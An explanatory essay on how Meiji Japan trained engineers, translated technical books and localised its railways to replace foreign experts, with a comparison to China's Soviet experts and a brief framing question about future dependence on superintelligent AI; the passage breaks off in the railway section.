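# How Meiji Japan and Maoist China ended their dependence on foreign experts, and whether dependence on superintelligent AI could be ended the same way

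## Why Japan and China hired foreign experts, and what it means to end dependence

After 1868 the Japanese government hired well over a thousand foreign engineers, teachers, craftsmen and advisers to help build railways, shipyards, schools and a banking system. Within about twenty years it had replaced most of them with Japanese it had trained. In the 1950s China relied on Soviet experts for steel plants, ministries and universities, until the Soviet government recalled nearly all of them in the summer of 1960. Both countries meant to end their dependence eventually, but only Japan did so on its own timetable.

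Historians call the foreigners Japan hired *oyatoi gaikokujin* ("hired foreigners"), or oyatoi for short. Strictly, the term covers those whom the Meiji government (1868–1912) employed on fixed contracts, usually for two or three years. "Soviet experts" means the advisers, engineers, teachers and technicians whom the Soviet Union sent to work in China between 1949 and 1960.

People concerned with AI look at Japan and China because each country's government let foreigners who knew far more than its own people run important activities, and later had to carry on without them. They want to know whether a society that relied on superintelligent AI, meaning AI much more capable than the best people in nearly every field, could also carry on without it.

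### Japan and the unequal treaties

For more than two centuries the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, had confined dealings with Europeans to a Dutch trading post at Nagasaki. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with a squadron of warships. The shogunate could not match his guns, and the next year it agreed to open two ports. In 1858 it signed commercial treaties with the United States and four European powers.

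The Japanese came to call these the unequal treaties, and they resented two provisions most. Under extraterritoriality, a foreigner accused of a crime in Japan was tried by his own consul, not a Japanese court. The treaties also fixed import duties at low rates, so the government could neither protect new industries nor raise much revenue from imports. Japanese officials had a larger fear that their country could be colonised next, because Britain had defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42 and other powers had followed Britain into China.

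In the Meiji Restoration of 1868, samurai from the south-western domains overthrew the shogunate in the emperor's name. The new leaders wanted a rich country with a strong army, and they wanted to end the treaties. Both aims required things that hardly anyone in Japan knew how to make or run. Hiring foreigners was the quick way to get them, but it was dangerous for a government trying to escape foreign control. According to Borriello, in *The oyatoi gaikokujin (御雇い外国人) and the Modernization of the Educational System*, the leaders dealt with this danger by keeping management in Japanese hands, paying the whole cost themselves and replacing foreigners with trained Japanese as soon as they could.

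Japan also had reason to hurry because foreign experts were expensive. Uemura (2008), in *Salaries of Oyatoi (Japan’s Foreign Employees) in Early Meiji*, found that Western craftsmen in Japan earned between 6 and 13 times as much as Japanese stonemasons, who were well paid by local standards. By contrast, British workers in Norwegian textile mills in the 1860s earned only about 1.5 times the local wage.

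Treaty revision took until the 1890s. Ericson's *Western “Money Doctors” in Early Meiji Japan* recounts that Alexander von Siebold, a German interpreter and oyatoi, helped the Japanese ambassador in London conclude the Anglo-Japanese treaty of 1894. That treaty abolished extraterritoriality from 1899 and began the recovery of control over tariffs, which Japan completed in 1911. Average import duties rose from about 4 per cent in 1893 to about 20 per cent in 1913. So throughout the period when Japan was replacing its foreign staff, it had almost no power to protect the industries they were helping to start.

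A short timeline for Japan:

- 1853–54: Perry's squadron forces the opening of the first ports.
- 1858: The shogunate signs the main unequal treaties.
- 1868: The Meiji Restoration brings in a new central government.
- 1871–73: Senior ministers tour the United States and Europe to study factories, courts and schools.
- 1874: The central government has about 520 foreigners on its payroll, close to the peak.
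- 1894: Britain agrees to give up extraterritoriality.
- 1899: Extraterritoriality ends, and the oyatoi system ends with it.
- 1911: Japan regains full control of its tariffs.

### China, the Soviet alliance and the embargo

When the Chinese Communist Party took power in October 1949, China had been through twelve years of war, first against Japan and then a civil war. Manchuria, in the north-east, held much of the country's heavy industry, but Soviet troops had carried off a good part of its machinery in 1945 and 1946. Chinese mills made about 158,000 tonnes of steel in 1949, roughly a sixth of the wartime peak. Yet Mao Zedong had told the party's congress in 1945 that a victorious revolution would turn China from an agricultural country into an industrial one. Zhang (2021), in *Foreign experts in the People's Republic of China*, argues that poverty and outdated technology meant China had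 to learn from abroad, and that hiring foreign experts was the logical way to do it.

In practice, China could get machines, blueprints and experts only from the Soviet Union and its allies. In February 1950 China and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of friendship, alliance and mutual assistance, and the Soviet Union also lent China 300 million dollars, which China spent largely on Soviet equipment. The United States and its allies were already restricting exports of strategic goods to communist countries. After Chinese troops entered the Korean War late in 1950, the United States cut off trade with China, and in May 1951 the United Nations General Assembly called on its members to stop sending China arms and strategic materials. Meiji Japan, by contrast, could hire a Briton for its railways, a Frenchman for its dockyard and a German for its medical school, and could let any one of them go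 without offending the others.

An agreement of 27 March 1950 set the experts' working conditions. Zhang groups the experts by how they came. One group served under a Soviet general adviser and included advisers to the central commissions for law, finance and culture, technical tutors in factories, professors and hospital doctors. Another group came with particular aid projects under technical assistance agreements. A few came for a single job, such as fighting an insect plague or surveying forests from the air. From October 1958, at the Soviet party's suggestion, all of them were called "experts" rather than "advisers". By June 1960 China had employed more than 12,000 Soviet experts and 821 East Germans.

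The Chinese Communists wanted self-reliance before they allied with the Soviet Union. In January 1945 Mao wrote that they hoped for foreign aid but could not depend on it. Chinese engineers later worked beside Soviet ones partly so they could take over from them, but China did not control how long they had to learn.

A short timeline for China:

- October 1949: Mao proclaims the People's Republic.
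- February and March 1950: China and the Soviet Union sign the alliance and then the agreement on experts.
- December 1950 to May 1951: The American embargo and the United Nations resolution close off most Western technology.
- 1953: China begins its first five-year plan, built around the 156 Projects, the large industrial projects of the 1950s that relied on Soviet help.
- 1956: The split between the two parties begins.
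- 18 July 1960: Moscow announces the withdrawal of its experts, the 1960 recall.

### How many oyatoi there were

Writers give two totals for the foreign experts Japan hired from 1868 to 1889, 2,299 and 2,690. Uemura's account of the sources mostly explains the difference. Historians have published two lists of names. One, from 1960, covers technology and industry and has 1,376 people. The other, from 1975, has about 2,300 and is evidently the source of the 2,299 figure. Uemura merged the lists and removed the many duplicates, which left 2,936 people. Of these, 2,690 took up their posts by 1890, some of them under the shogunate before 1868. The larger total is therefore higher because it draws on both lists, and it does not strictly cover 1868 to 1889.

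Neither total is exact. *Unknown persons with names in Japanese writing*, from the biographical website Meiji-Portraits, reviews the 1,940 Europeans and Americans in the 1975 list. Of these, 465 appear only under a Japanese phonetic spelling, and the site could not recover the original names of 211 of them. At least two men are listed twice.

A bigger problem is deciding who counts as an oyatoi. About 39 per cent of the people in the merged lists worked for private employers, so they were not oyatoi in the strict sense. Excluding them leaves roughly 1,640 who served ministries, prefectures or the armed forces, which is within the range of 1,500 to 2,000 that Borriello calls conservative.

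The table compares the merged lists with the Japanese government's list of its own foreign employees for one year, 1872. *International Cultural Exchange in the Prewar Period*, from Japan's education ministry (MEXT), reports the 1872 list.

| Nationality | All employers, up to 1890 | Share | Average years served | Average monthly pay (yen) | Government only, 1872 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 1,127 | 41.9% | 3.4 | 183 | 119 |
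| American | 414 | 15.4% | 3.2 | 207 | 16 |
| French | 333 | 12.4% | 3.6 | 219 | 50 |
| Chinese | 250 | 9.3% | 1.2 | 32 | 9 |
| German | 215 | 8.0% | 3.9 | 245 | 8 |
| Dutch | 99 | 3.7% | 3.8 | 246 | 2 |
| Filipino | 79 | 2.9% | 0.9 | 28 | 0 |
| Other or unknown | 173 | 6.4% | – | – | 10 |
| Total | 2,690 | 100% | 3.1 | 180 | 214 |

The 2,690 were not all experts, as the pay column indicates. Most of the Filipinos were sailors and stokers on the ships that served Japan's lighthouses, and many of the Chinese processed tea, crewed ships or cooked. Craftsmen (a category in which Uemura includes cooks and performers) made up 37 per cent of the total, teachers 22 per cent and engineers 14 per cent.

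The mix changed over time. The French share was high in the last years of the shogunate because of the shipyard at Yokosuka, then fell quickly. Craftsmen dominated until about 1880, and engineers overtook them in 1883. By the early 1890s teachers were more than 60 per cent of those in the official yearbooks, and many of them taught languages. Uemura tentatively suggests that Japan first needed workers to install machines and keep them running, and later needed people who could choose and introduce more advanced ones. The lists are a poor guide to how fast foreigners left, because they are missing names after 1878, when their totals fall well below those in the yearbooks.

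### What it means to end dependence

A country depends on an outside expert if an important activity would stop or get much worse when the expert left. Counting foreigners is therefore not enough to establish dependence. Siebold worked for the Japanese government for four decades, but that by itself does not show that any office would have closed without him. A country can depend seriously on a single foreman if he alone knows how to run a furnace. Reversal means regaining the ability to carry on the activity without the outside expert, and without more damage than the country can bear. The definition includes this limit because almost any country could manage without almost anyone if it accepted enough damage. The conditions of reversal are the features of a case that made reversal possible.

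An employer of foreign experts needs to acquire equipment, codified knowledge and know-how. Suppose a village that has never baked bread wants a bakery. It can buy an oven, and perhaps the plans for building one. This is equipment transfer, the supply of machinery, plant and blueprints from abroad. The village can also get a recipe book, which is codified knowledge if it is in a language the villagers read. Finally, it can pay a baker to work beside them for a season, until they can tell by touch when the dough is ready. This is know-how transfer, in which foreign experts train local engineers, supervisors and technicians. Uemura likewise names machines, documents and people as the carriers of technology, and says workers pick up a craftsman's skill by watching and copying because it is so hard to write down.

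Each can arrive without the others. Hayashi's *The Japanese Experience in Technology* (1990), which summarizes a United Nations University research project, reports a common complaint in developing countries that Japan and other exporters had sold them machines but withheld the know-how. Hayashi concedes that the complaint had some basis. Documents help only those who can read them. Zhang describes how China closed or merged most of its university English departments in 1952 while expanding the teaching of Russian. A generation of Chinese engineers could then read Soviet manuals, but much Western technical writing remained inaccessible to them. After the split with the Soviet Union, China had to reverse this policy, and in 1964 it made English the first foreign language in its schools.

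"Ending dependence" on foreign experts can mean three things: the experts leave, local people become able to do the work without them, or the country builds its own equipment, designs its own products and needs nothing from outside. People easily confuse these, partly because only the experts' departure has a definite date.

Most of the foreign experts in Japan had left by the 1890s, but Hayashi places the country's first success in developing its own modern technology in the 1910s and 1920s. In China, the experts' departure in 1960 did not show whether local people could do the work, and it did not end the need for foreign machines. By Zhang's account, China bought 84 sets of equipment and technology from ten other countries, including Japan, in the first half of the 1960s.

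Reversal, as defined above, is the villagers baking without the baker. It does not require them to make the oven. Hayashi offers a finer scale, with five stages on the way to technological self-reliance:

1. operating the machines;
2. maintaining them;
3. repairing them and making small modifications;
4. designing new systems;
5. manufacturing at home.

Hayashi argues that a country cannot skip any of these stages, and complains that discussion tends to jump from operation to manufacture and neglect repair. The rule is generalised from Japanese case studies, and it needed adjusting even within the project. Hayashi's colleague Hoshino Yoshiro observed that skilled workers in China could sometimes improve a machine before there was any national standard for maintaining it, which would swap the second and third stages. Hayashi also doesn't think every country needs to, or could, reach the last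 stage in every branch of technology. How many stages a country must complete before it can do without foreign experts depends on the activity and on whether anyone will still sell it the machines.

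## Japan trains engineers and translates technical books to replace its foreign staff

Most Meiji ministries that hired oyatoi went about replacing them in much the same way:

1. The ministry hired a foreigner on a short contract, which it could renew or let lapse.
2. It attached young Japanese officials to him, who learned the work by doing it beside him.
3. It opened a school with foreign teachers, to train more people than one man could teach on the job.
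4. It sent the best graduates abroad for further study.
5. When they came home, it gave them the foreigners' posts.

In practice the steps overlapped, and the idea behind them was older than the Meiji government. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) quotes a purchasing agent of the shogunate who thought that shipping home "a dead machine" was not enough and that Japan also needed "a live machine", meaning a foreign instructor.

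The post office is a small example of the second step. Samuel Bryan, an American, ran the Japanese post office at Yokohama, which handled foreign mail. According to Hunter's *Mobilising human resources to build a national communications network* (2024), the government assigned Japanese staff to work with him and paid him an extra ¥100 a month to train them. In May 1872 it also set out to recruit ten men of about 20, who had to translate up to thirty English sentences to get in. They spent part of their time in the post offices that Britain, France and the United States ran at Yokohama. Each earned ¥7 a month, so all ten would have earned less than Bryan's training bonus.

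The telegraph service moved on to training staff in a school almost immediately, because foreign engineers were expensive and demand was growing. The school opened in Tokyo in 1873, took recruits aged 12 to 20 and had a telegraph line for them to practise on. Hunter reports that it had more than 1,500 graduates by the 1890s. The Finance Ministry opened a banking school on the same principle.

### What the foreigners cost

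Uemura calculates that between 1872 and 1890 foreigners in government service earned an average of ¥209 a month, while those with private employers earned ¥124. Foreign engineers averaged ¥310. A Japanese graduate of the government's own engineering college started on at most ¥30 a month, so a ministry could hire ten graduates for what it paid one foreign engineer.

The table gives Uemura's figures for the main employers.

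| Employer | Average years served | Average monthly pay (yen) | Recorded pay up to 1890 (million yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Works | 3.4 | 167 | 5.1 |
| Ministry of Education | 4.0 | 266 | 3.3 |
| Ministry of Finance | 4.8 | 290 | 1.1 |
| Home Ministry | 4.3 | 269 | 1.1 |
| Foreign Ministry | 8.6 | 439 | 1.0 |
| Army and navy | 4.0 | 195 | 2.5 |
| Private employers | 2.0 | 125 | 3.3 |
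| All, including others | 3.1 | 180 | 19.8 |

The totals are too low because Uemura's lists have gaps. The pay at Public Works looks modest only because the ministry employed so many craftsmen and sailors. Short contracts made it easy to let foreigners go, but the Foreign Ministry, unlike the others, chose to keep its few foreigners for a long time. Henry Denison, an American lawyer, advised it from 1880 until his death in 1914.

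Foreigners also became more expensive to attract. The ministries paid them in silver yen, and silver was losing value against gold. A silver yen fell from about 4 shillings and 7 pence in 1872 to 3 shillings and 1 penny in 1888, so it took more yen to attract a British engineer who compared the offer with wages at home. Average pay in yen rose steeply from the mid-1880s, and Uemura suggests that employers raised it to make Japan attractive again.

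In 1874, the Japanese government's foreign staff took up far less of the national budget than the 33.7 per cent that popular accounts often repeat. Those accounts say that 520 foreigners cost ¥2.272 million. Official returns put the state's total spending that year at £9.32 million, or about ¥44 million at the exchange rate of the time, so ¥2.272 million would have been about 5 per cent. The salary bill also looks too high, since 520 people at Uemura's average of ¥209 a month would have cost about ¥1.3 million a year, or 3 per cent of spending. For 1876, Juhász and colleagues cite an estimate by the historian Hazel Jones of about 2 per cent.

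Jones does report shares of a third or more, but only for single institutions. Foreign staff accounted for a third of the University of Tokyo's budget, half of the Ministry of Education's and, in 1879, two-thirds of the public works budget. So the 33.7 per cent is probably a share of one ministry's budget, and the best candidate is Public Works. In that case, ¥2.272 million would be the ministry's whole budget, not its salary bill, and its foreign staff would have cost about ¥766,000. That is nearly 60 per cent of the estimated ¥1.3 million for the whole government, which is a little high but believable, since Public Works employed 55 per cent of the foreigners whom Uemura places in the civilian ministries. Only the ministry's accounts for 1874 could confirm which budget the figure refers to, but it cannot be the national budget.

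Japan replaced its foreign staff so quickly partly because the financial pressure fell on the ministries that employed them, which could also train their replacements. The state as a whole could afford the oyatoi, as these foreign employees were called. A new land tax in 1873 had given it a stable revenue, and by 1884 it raised about eight times as much tax per head as China did.

### The Imperial College of Engineering

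The government set up the Ministry of Public Works in 1870 to build railways, telegraphs, lighthouses, mines and shipyards. Yamao Yōzō, who ran it as vice-minister for much of the 1870s, was one of five young samurai who had secretly left Japan in 1863 to study in Britain. He led the founding of a college inside the ministry to train engineers to replace the foreigners. The ministry created the college in 1871, opened it in 1873 and in 1877 gave it the name known in English as the Imperial College of Engineering.

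The College's first principal was Henry Dyer, a Scottish engineer in his mid-twenties. He had studied at Glasgow under William Rankine, whose engineering manuals became the College's textbooks. The foreign staff taught in English, and students spent long stretches of the six-year course working in mines and companies. *Seeking employment during Japan's early industrialisation* (Wada, 2024) lists seven subjects at the start: civil engineering, mechanical engineering, telegraphy, architecture, practical chemistry, mining, and metallurgy. These reflected the ministry's departments, so students were in effect preparing for the types of posts that foreigners then held.

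Most of the early students, about fifty a year, studied at government expense and in return owed the ministry seven years' service. Anyone who left for a private company was supposed to pay a penalty of ¥700, nearly two years' starting salary, though the ministry seems to have been flexible about collecting it.

The first 23 students graduated in 1879. The government chose eleven of them for further study and sent them to Britain in 1880. One of them, Tatsuno Kingo, had learned architecture at the College from an Englishman, Josiah Conder. Tatsuno trained in London, came home in 1883 and took over Conder's professorship the next year. Dyer had gone back to Scotland in 1882. Wada concludes that the ministry achieved its aim of replacing foreign engineers with Japanese ones early on, although the railways made the change in stages.

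Study abroad cost much less than the foreign staff (oyatoi). It never took more than 0.2 per cent of government spending in the 1870s, about a tenth of the share spent on foreign staff in 1876. But a student sent abroad with no English and no engineering would have spent years catching up. The College's graduates had already studied both for six years, which is presumably why it mattered that they trained there before going abroad.

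By 1886 the College had admitted 493 students. Of these, 211 graduated from the College, and another 100 finished at the Imperial University, which absorbed the College that year. A little over a third apparently finished at neither.

### Graduates before there was industry

When Yamao was planning the College, critics objected that Japan had no industry for engineers to work in. In an 1891 speech, Yasunaga Yoshiaki, who graduated in the College's second class, recalled Yamao's answer: "if you create people, they will find industry." Yasunaga regretted that industry had still not grown as fast as the number of engineers.

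The ministry had foreseen the problem. In October 1875, four years before anyone graduated, the minister, Itō Hirobumi, arranged for engineers to go on leave in slack periods and do odd jobs at the main office. Budget cuts followed, and from 1878 the College admitted almost nobody at public expense. In May 1882 the ministry released its scholars from their seven years' service because it could no longer promise them work.

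Some of the new engineers could not find work. Iwasaki Hikomatsu, a mechanical engineer who graduated in May 1883, was suddenly free to take any job but could not find one until a personal contact got him into the navy's ships bureau. Kadono Chōkurō studied railway engineering on a government scholarship but had no job when he graduated in 1891, and he went to the United States. When he returned in 1896 he had many job offers, and he remarked that "it was society, not me, that had gotten better."

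Private firms were a poor alternative for most of the 1880s, for several reasons.

The Onoda cement works could not afford engineers. A minister who visited in 1883 was surprised to find none there and told the manager to invite the ministry's chief engineer to inspect the plant. The manager feared the cost. The minister eventually sent the engineer on government orders, and the engineer found nothing wrong.

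**Foremen ran the workshops.** They hired, trained and paid their own teams, and kept their skills secret. Kuwada Gonpei, an engineer at the Kawasaki shipyard from 1903, remembered that craftsmen would not start a job on a supervisor's orders until their own foreman agreed. The young graduates could only walk quietly round the factory.

**Educated men looked down on private work.** Most early students came from samurai families, which made up about a fifteenth of the population, and they wanted to be officials. In 1884 one engineer turned down a job at a Tokyo gasworks after learning that the gasworks would be privatised, saying there was no honour in the private sector.

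So the graduates mostly stayed with the state. Wada found that of the 25 who had studied chemistry at the College by 1885, 88 per cent went into public posts and only two into private companies. Japan as a whole had 86 engineers in 1880, including men who had learned directly from foreigners or abroad before there were any schools, and all of them worked for the government. In 1890 it had 482, of whom 182 worked in the private sector. By 1900, private employers had more than half.

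Much of this evidence comes from memoirs, which Wada treats with caution. Successful men like to exaggerate their early struggles, but those who never succeeded mostly did not write memoirs, so the reality may have been worse than the stories. The employment figures, which do not depend on memory, support the general picture.

For the purpose of replacing foreigners, a surplus of engineers was much safer than a shortage. Foreign engineers had worked mainly for the government, and a few hundred Japanese were enough to take over from them. The surplus also let companies hire Japanese engineers when they finally wanted them, during the business boom of 1886–89. Sugahara Kōran, who graduated in 1886, was earning ¥35 a month at the government's Railway Bureau and moved to a private employer in 1888 for ¥120. Kikuchi Kyōzō, a mechanical engineer from the class of 1885, joined a cotton-spinning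 company in 1887 on condition that it pay for him to study abroad. No company in 1873 would have paid to train either of them, but the state did so at a loss, years before it could know whether anyone would want them.

The trouble with the foremen shows a limit of college training. Graduates arrived with knowledge that could be written down, but without the foremen's feel for materials and machines. At Tōyō Bōseki, a leading spinning company, the two groups were still competing around the time of the First World War.

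### Putting the knowledge into Japanese

The College's students could read Rankine because they had learned English, but Japan could not teach English to everyone who might want to build a steam engine, such as a mill owner in Osaka. The alternative was to translate technical books into Japanese. At first nobody could do this well, because Japanese had no words for most of what the books described.

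Japan's first cotton mill shows how awkward it was to rely on translated technical books. In the 1850s the lord of Satsuma acquired an English book on cotton spinning. His technical adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu, read Dutch but not English, so the lord sent the book to Nagasaki to be translated into Dutch, which took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired Ishikawa.

Translators needed new words that everyone would use. A French reader could guess what the English word "telegraph" meant because French built its own word from the same Greek roots, but a Japanese reader could not. Translators at the Institute of Barbarian Books, which the shogunate set up soon after Perry's arrival, settled on building new terms from Chinese characters that every literate Japanese already knew. In 1866 Fukuzawa Yukichi, a government translator, coined *denshin*, "electric message",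 for the telegraph. A reader might not guess the meaning the first time but would have little trouble remembering it.

Dictionaries then standardized the new vocabulary. The Institute printed 200 copies of a pocket English–Japanese dictionary in 1862 and many more in 1866. A much larger dictionary with more technical terms followed in 1871. Juhász and colleagues traced when the words in the largest modern Japanese dictionary were first recorded. Before the 1860s, about 100 new words appeared each year. The rate rose to about 500 after the 1866 printing and to more than 1,000 after the 1871 dictionary. It had barely changed in the ten years after Perry's arrival, even though the Americans had brought a working locomotive and a telegraph to show off.

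The state also paid for most of the translating. Of the people Juhász and colleagues could identify who had translated a technical book between 1870 and 1885, 74 per cent had been government employees. They argue that private publishers held back because a rival could paraphrase a translation and sell it as a new book. Japanese translators had translated 8 Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, and by 1900 the total was 608. Several large spinning mills ran schools for their male workers, with textbooks drawn mainly from translated catalogues and instructions of Platt Brothers, the Lancashire machine makers.

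A book stayed in Japan after an oyatoi's contract ended, and any number of people could learn from copies of it at once.

### Measuring what the books did

To find out whether the translations mattered, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein first counted technical books in 33 languages, using the catalogues of national and other large libraries. They included works on agriculture, applied science, commerce, industry and technology, but not pure science or medicine. In 1870, 84 per cent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, while 71 books were in Arabic. Japanese was no better supplied than most languages outside western Europe, but between 1880 and 1890 the number in Japan's national library rose from 706 to 2,823. That was more than any European language except English and French had in 1870.

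Japan's exports shifted towards manufactures soon afterwards. Until 1883 manufactures made up about a quarter of exports, with no upward trend. Their share roughly tripled from its low point in 1883 to 1896, then stayed near 60 per cent until the Second World War.

Japan's industries could have grown alongside its supply of technical books without the books causing the growth, so the study looks for a more specific pattern. If the books did cause it, the industries with the most to learn from them should have grown fastest, and only once the books existed. The rapid arrival of technical books in Japanese serves as a natural experiment, a change that lets researchers compare before and after roughly as they would in a laboratory.

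They needed a measure of how much each industry had to learn. They took summaries of the British patents issued between 1780 and 1852, which cover most of the inventions of the Industrial Revolution, and 460 English-language manuals on how to make particular goods. They then scored each industry by how closely the wording of its manuals matched the wording of the patents. They call the score British Patent Relevance, or BPR. For industry *i*,

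BPR*ᵢ* = (P · M*ᵢ*) / (|P| × |M*ᵢ*|)

P lists how often each word or two-word phrase occurs in the patents, with less weight on words that are common everywhere. M*ᵢ* is the same kind of list for the industry's manuals. The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so a long manual does not score higher just for being long.

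Suppose there were only three words, "spindle", "steam" and "hearth", and the patents used them 3, 4 and 0 times. A spinning manual that used them 4, 3 and 0 times would score 24/25, or 0.96. A charcoal manual that used them 0, 3 and 4 times would score 12/25, or 0.48. Real scores are far lower because real vocabularies are so large. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, and lead scored lowest, at 0.007. The measure uses only British and other English-language texts, so an industry's score cannot be high merely because Japanese translators favoured industries that were already doing well.

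The basic test compares 71 Japanese industries between the early 1880s and the late 1900s:

export growth*ᵢ* = a + b × BPR*ᵢ* + error*ᵢ*

The estimate of *b* is 0.121, with a standard error of 0.033. This means that exports grew about 12 percentage points a year faster in an industry whose BPR was one standard deviation higher. Productivity, which the researchers had to infer from trade flows, grew about 1.2 points a year faster. In an earlier version of the paper, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2024) compared an industry at the 75th percentile of BPR with one at the 25th, and estimated gaps of 15 points a year for exports and 1.4 for productivity.

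Twelve extra percentage points of export growth a year for 25 years would multiply an industry's exports about seventeenfold relative to the other industry's. That is conceivable mainly because many Japanese manufactures started from almost nothing. BPR explains only about 11 per cent of the variation in export growth between industries, so other factors account for most of it.

### What else could explain the result

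Across the other 36 countries and regions in the data, exports grew more slowly on average in industries with high BPR, so a worldwide boom in those industries does not explain Japan's growth in them. Regions that spoke English, French, German or Italian did better in these industries than the rest did, though the effect was smaller than in Japan.

Another possible explanation is that a long-standing feature of Japan, such as its culture, its literacy before 1868 or its natural resources, suited it to these industries. If so, the pattern should have been there from the start. But between 1875 and 1880 Japanese exports grew more slowly in the high-BPR industries, just as in other poor countries. The relationship had turned positive by about 1890, though it was too weak to distinguish from chance, and was strong by 1895. That was 37 years after the treaties opened Japan to trade and 27 years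 after the Restoration, so it is hard to credit either event alone.

The result also held when Juhász and colleagues removed textiles, removed metals, kept only manufactures, or left out sales to the rest of Asia. It held when they allowed for how much steam power each industry used, and when they replaced the early patents with later British and American ones.

However, the timing test cannot rule out the effects of other changes in Japan in the same few years. The falling price of silver made Japanese goods cheaper in countries on the gold standard. The business boom began in 1886. School enrolment rose from 40 per cent of boys and 15 per cent of girls in 1874 to 91 and 72 per cent by 1890. Any of these changes could explain the result only if it helped spinning much more than, say, tea. The cheaper currency might have done that to some extent, since manufacturers could probably expand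 output faster than tea growers.

The most serious rival explanation is that engineers, rather than books, produced the pattern. College graduates began moving into private industry in the late 1880s, just when the pattern appears, and engineers are most useful in the industries with the most machinery. Juhász and colleagues cite work by the economist Serguey Braguinsky on Japanese cotton mills in 1893 and 1898. Mills with at least one college-educated engineer mixed their cotton differently, ran many more spindles, and had higher productivity and returns than mills without one. Juhász and colleagues do not separate the effect of the books from the effect of the people who had read them, and it may be impossible to do so, because the Japanese government invested in both at the same time.

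The paper also claims that access to technical books in the local language was necessary for modern industry to spread. The evidence for this is thinner, since Japan is the only non-Western country in the data that made the change. Bombay fits the claim awkwardly, because it had a large cotton-spinning industry by the 1880s with very few technical books in Indian languages, though its mills relied heavily on managers and technicians from Lancashire. A country could evidently get factories without translating technical books, but it is less clear that it could then have replaced its foreign staff.

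Juhász and colleagues cite China as the reason they do not claim that books were sufficient. China had about 1,000 technical books in Chinese in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, many of them translated from Russian. Yet income per head was barely higher in 1961 than in 1950, which they attribute to Mao's economic policies.

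## Japanese railways: taking over driving, building and manufacture in turn

Japan's first railway opened in 1872, seven years before the engineering college produced its first graduates, so British staff filled posts at every level. Japanese staff were building lines and driving trains by 1880, but Japanese factories did not take over the supply of locomotives until about 1912.

### The first line

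In January 1868 the collapsing shogunate granted Anton Portman, an American diplomat, the right to build a railway from Edo (now Tokyo) to Yokohama. Americans would have financed, owned and controlled it. The Meiji government refused to honour the grant, and in December 1869 it decided to build and own the line itself with money borrowed in London. *Japan's discovery, import, and technical mastery of railways* (Harada, 1979) gives British policy much of the credit. The British minister, Sir Harry Parkes, urged Japanese leaders to keep the railway in their own hands, apparently because Britain wanted a trading partner more than a colony. The Japanese government intended from the start to train Japanese to take over the foreigners' jobs, which an American company would have had little reason to do.

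The Japanese officials in charge knew almost nothing about railways. When Edmund Morel, the British chief engineer, arrived in the spring of 1870, he asked them what gauge (the distance between the rails) they wanted, and they had to ask him what the word meant. The British ordered everything from locomotives to pencils from home, and the officials were in no position to object. It was Morel who told them not to import iron sleepers, the crosspieces under the rails, because Japan had plenty of good timber. They were lucky to have him, since they could hardly have spotted the waste themselves.

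Morel was also a keen teacher. In *Building Japan's First Railways*, Free describes how he took Japanese workers into his home on rainy days and lectured them on engineering and surveying. He urged the government to found an engineering school so that Japan could eventually run its railways without Europeans, and it did so in 1871. He died of tuberculosis that autumn, aged 30. According to *Express Train to Industrialization*, his assistant John Diack took over. R. Vicars Boyle, who had built railways in India, later became engineer-in-chief. Japan still needed a British chief engineer, but it was able to hire a replacement.

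The line ran 29 kilometres from Shimbashi, in Tokyo, to Yokohama, and opened on 14 October 1872. Harada lists the jobs that foreigners held, from director and engineer-in-chief, through traffic manager, draughtsman and storekeeper, to engine driver, blacksmith, mason, painter and platelayer (who lays and maintains track). The first director was William Cargill, who had managed a British bank's branch in Yokohama. On his advice, the government appointed a Japanese chief commissioner of railways to serve under him.

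### Inoue Masaru and the shrinking foreign staff

Inoue Masaru took charge of the government's railway division in 1871. He had gone to Britain in 1863 with Yamao Yōzō, the college's founder, and studied mining and civil engineering in London. The government had earlier put him in charge of the mint and the mines, which also relied on foreign advisers. *Meiji Modernizers* explains that the government chose him because he seemed likely to work well with the advisers.

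Inoue also knew enough to notice when the foreigners wasted money. He complained that British masons smoothed every face of each stone in a bridge wall, although only the top and bottom faces met other stones. Japanese masons had built castles for centuries by finishing only the faces that joined. He also complained that the British threw away sleepers that were not perfectly square. Free argues that the Japanese usually gave way in such disputes because the British had engineering diplomas and the Japanese had no formal training in the field.

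Inoue wanted to be near the building work, which had moved to the line between Kobe and Osaka. Yamao refused to let him move the railway's head office there, and Inoue resigned in 1873. After Itō Hirobumi settled the quarrel, Inoue returned in January 1874 and was allowed to move the office. In May 1877 the government opened a technical training centre in Osaka, so the railways did not have to rely entirely on the college in Tokyo.

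The table shows how many foreigners worked on the government railways. Most of the railway figures come from Free, and the 1876 figure comes from Harada. The totals for the whole government come from the official yearbooks, which Shirahata reproduces in *The modernization of transport and communications in Japan*.

| Date | Foreigners on the railways | All foreigners in government service |
|---|---|---|
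| 1870 | 19 | – |
| End of 1871 | 60 | – |
| 1872 | 82 | 369 |
| 1873 | 101 | 507 |
| 1876 | 104 | 469 |
| 1877 | 120 | 381 |
| June 1884 | 16 | 151 |

In 1877 nearly a third of the government's foreign employees worked on the railways. In 1884 only about a tenth did, so the railways reduced their foreign staff faster than the rest of the government.

The figure of 82 for 1872 is uncertain, because Shirahata also reports an official list from that year with only 52 foreigners in the railway office. But that list has only 213 foreigners in the whole government, against 369 in the yearbooks. It either left out many people or dates from early in the year, so 82 is more believable.

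Some of the fall in foreign staff after 1877 probably had nothing to do with training. The line from Kobe to Kyoto was finished that February, and the railway no longer needed all the men who had built it. But construction started again the next year, and the number of foreign staff kept falling.

Two editions of a directory of foreigners in East Asia show which railway jobs had passed to Japanese staff by 1889. *Directory and Chronicle 1874* lists 17 assistant engineers under Boyle, all foreign. In *Directory and Chronicle 1889*, Inoue heads the railway bureau and both chief engineers are Japanese. All five foreigners on the northern lines worked on locomotives: a superintendent, two foremen and two inspectors. The railway at Kobe still had a British traffic manager, a British resident engineer and another locomotive superintendent.

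### Driving trains and digging the Ōsakayama tunnel

From the start, each train had a British driver and a Japanese fireman, who stoked the boiler and could watch the driver at work. In April 1879, six and a half years after the line opened, a Japanese driver took a train between Shimbashi and Yokohama for the first time. The railway then moved quickly to put Japanese drivers on all its trains. Six and a half years seems a long apprenticeship for a short, flat line, and the railway may have waited as much out of caution as because the firemen still lacked skill.

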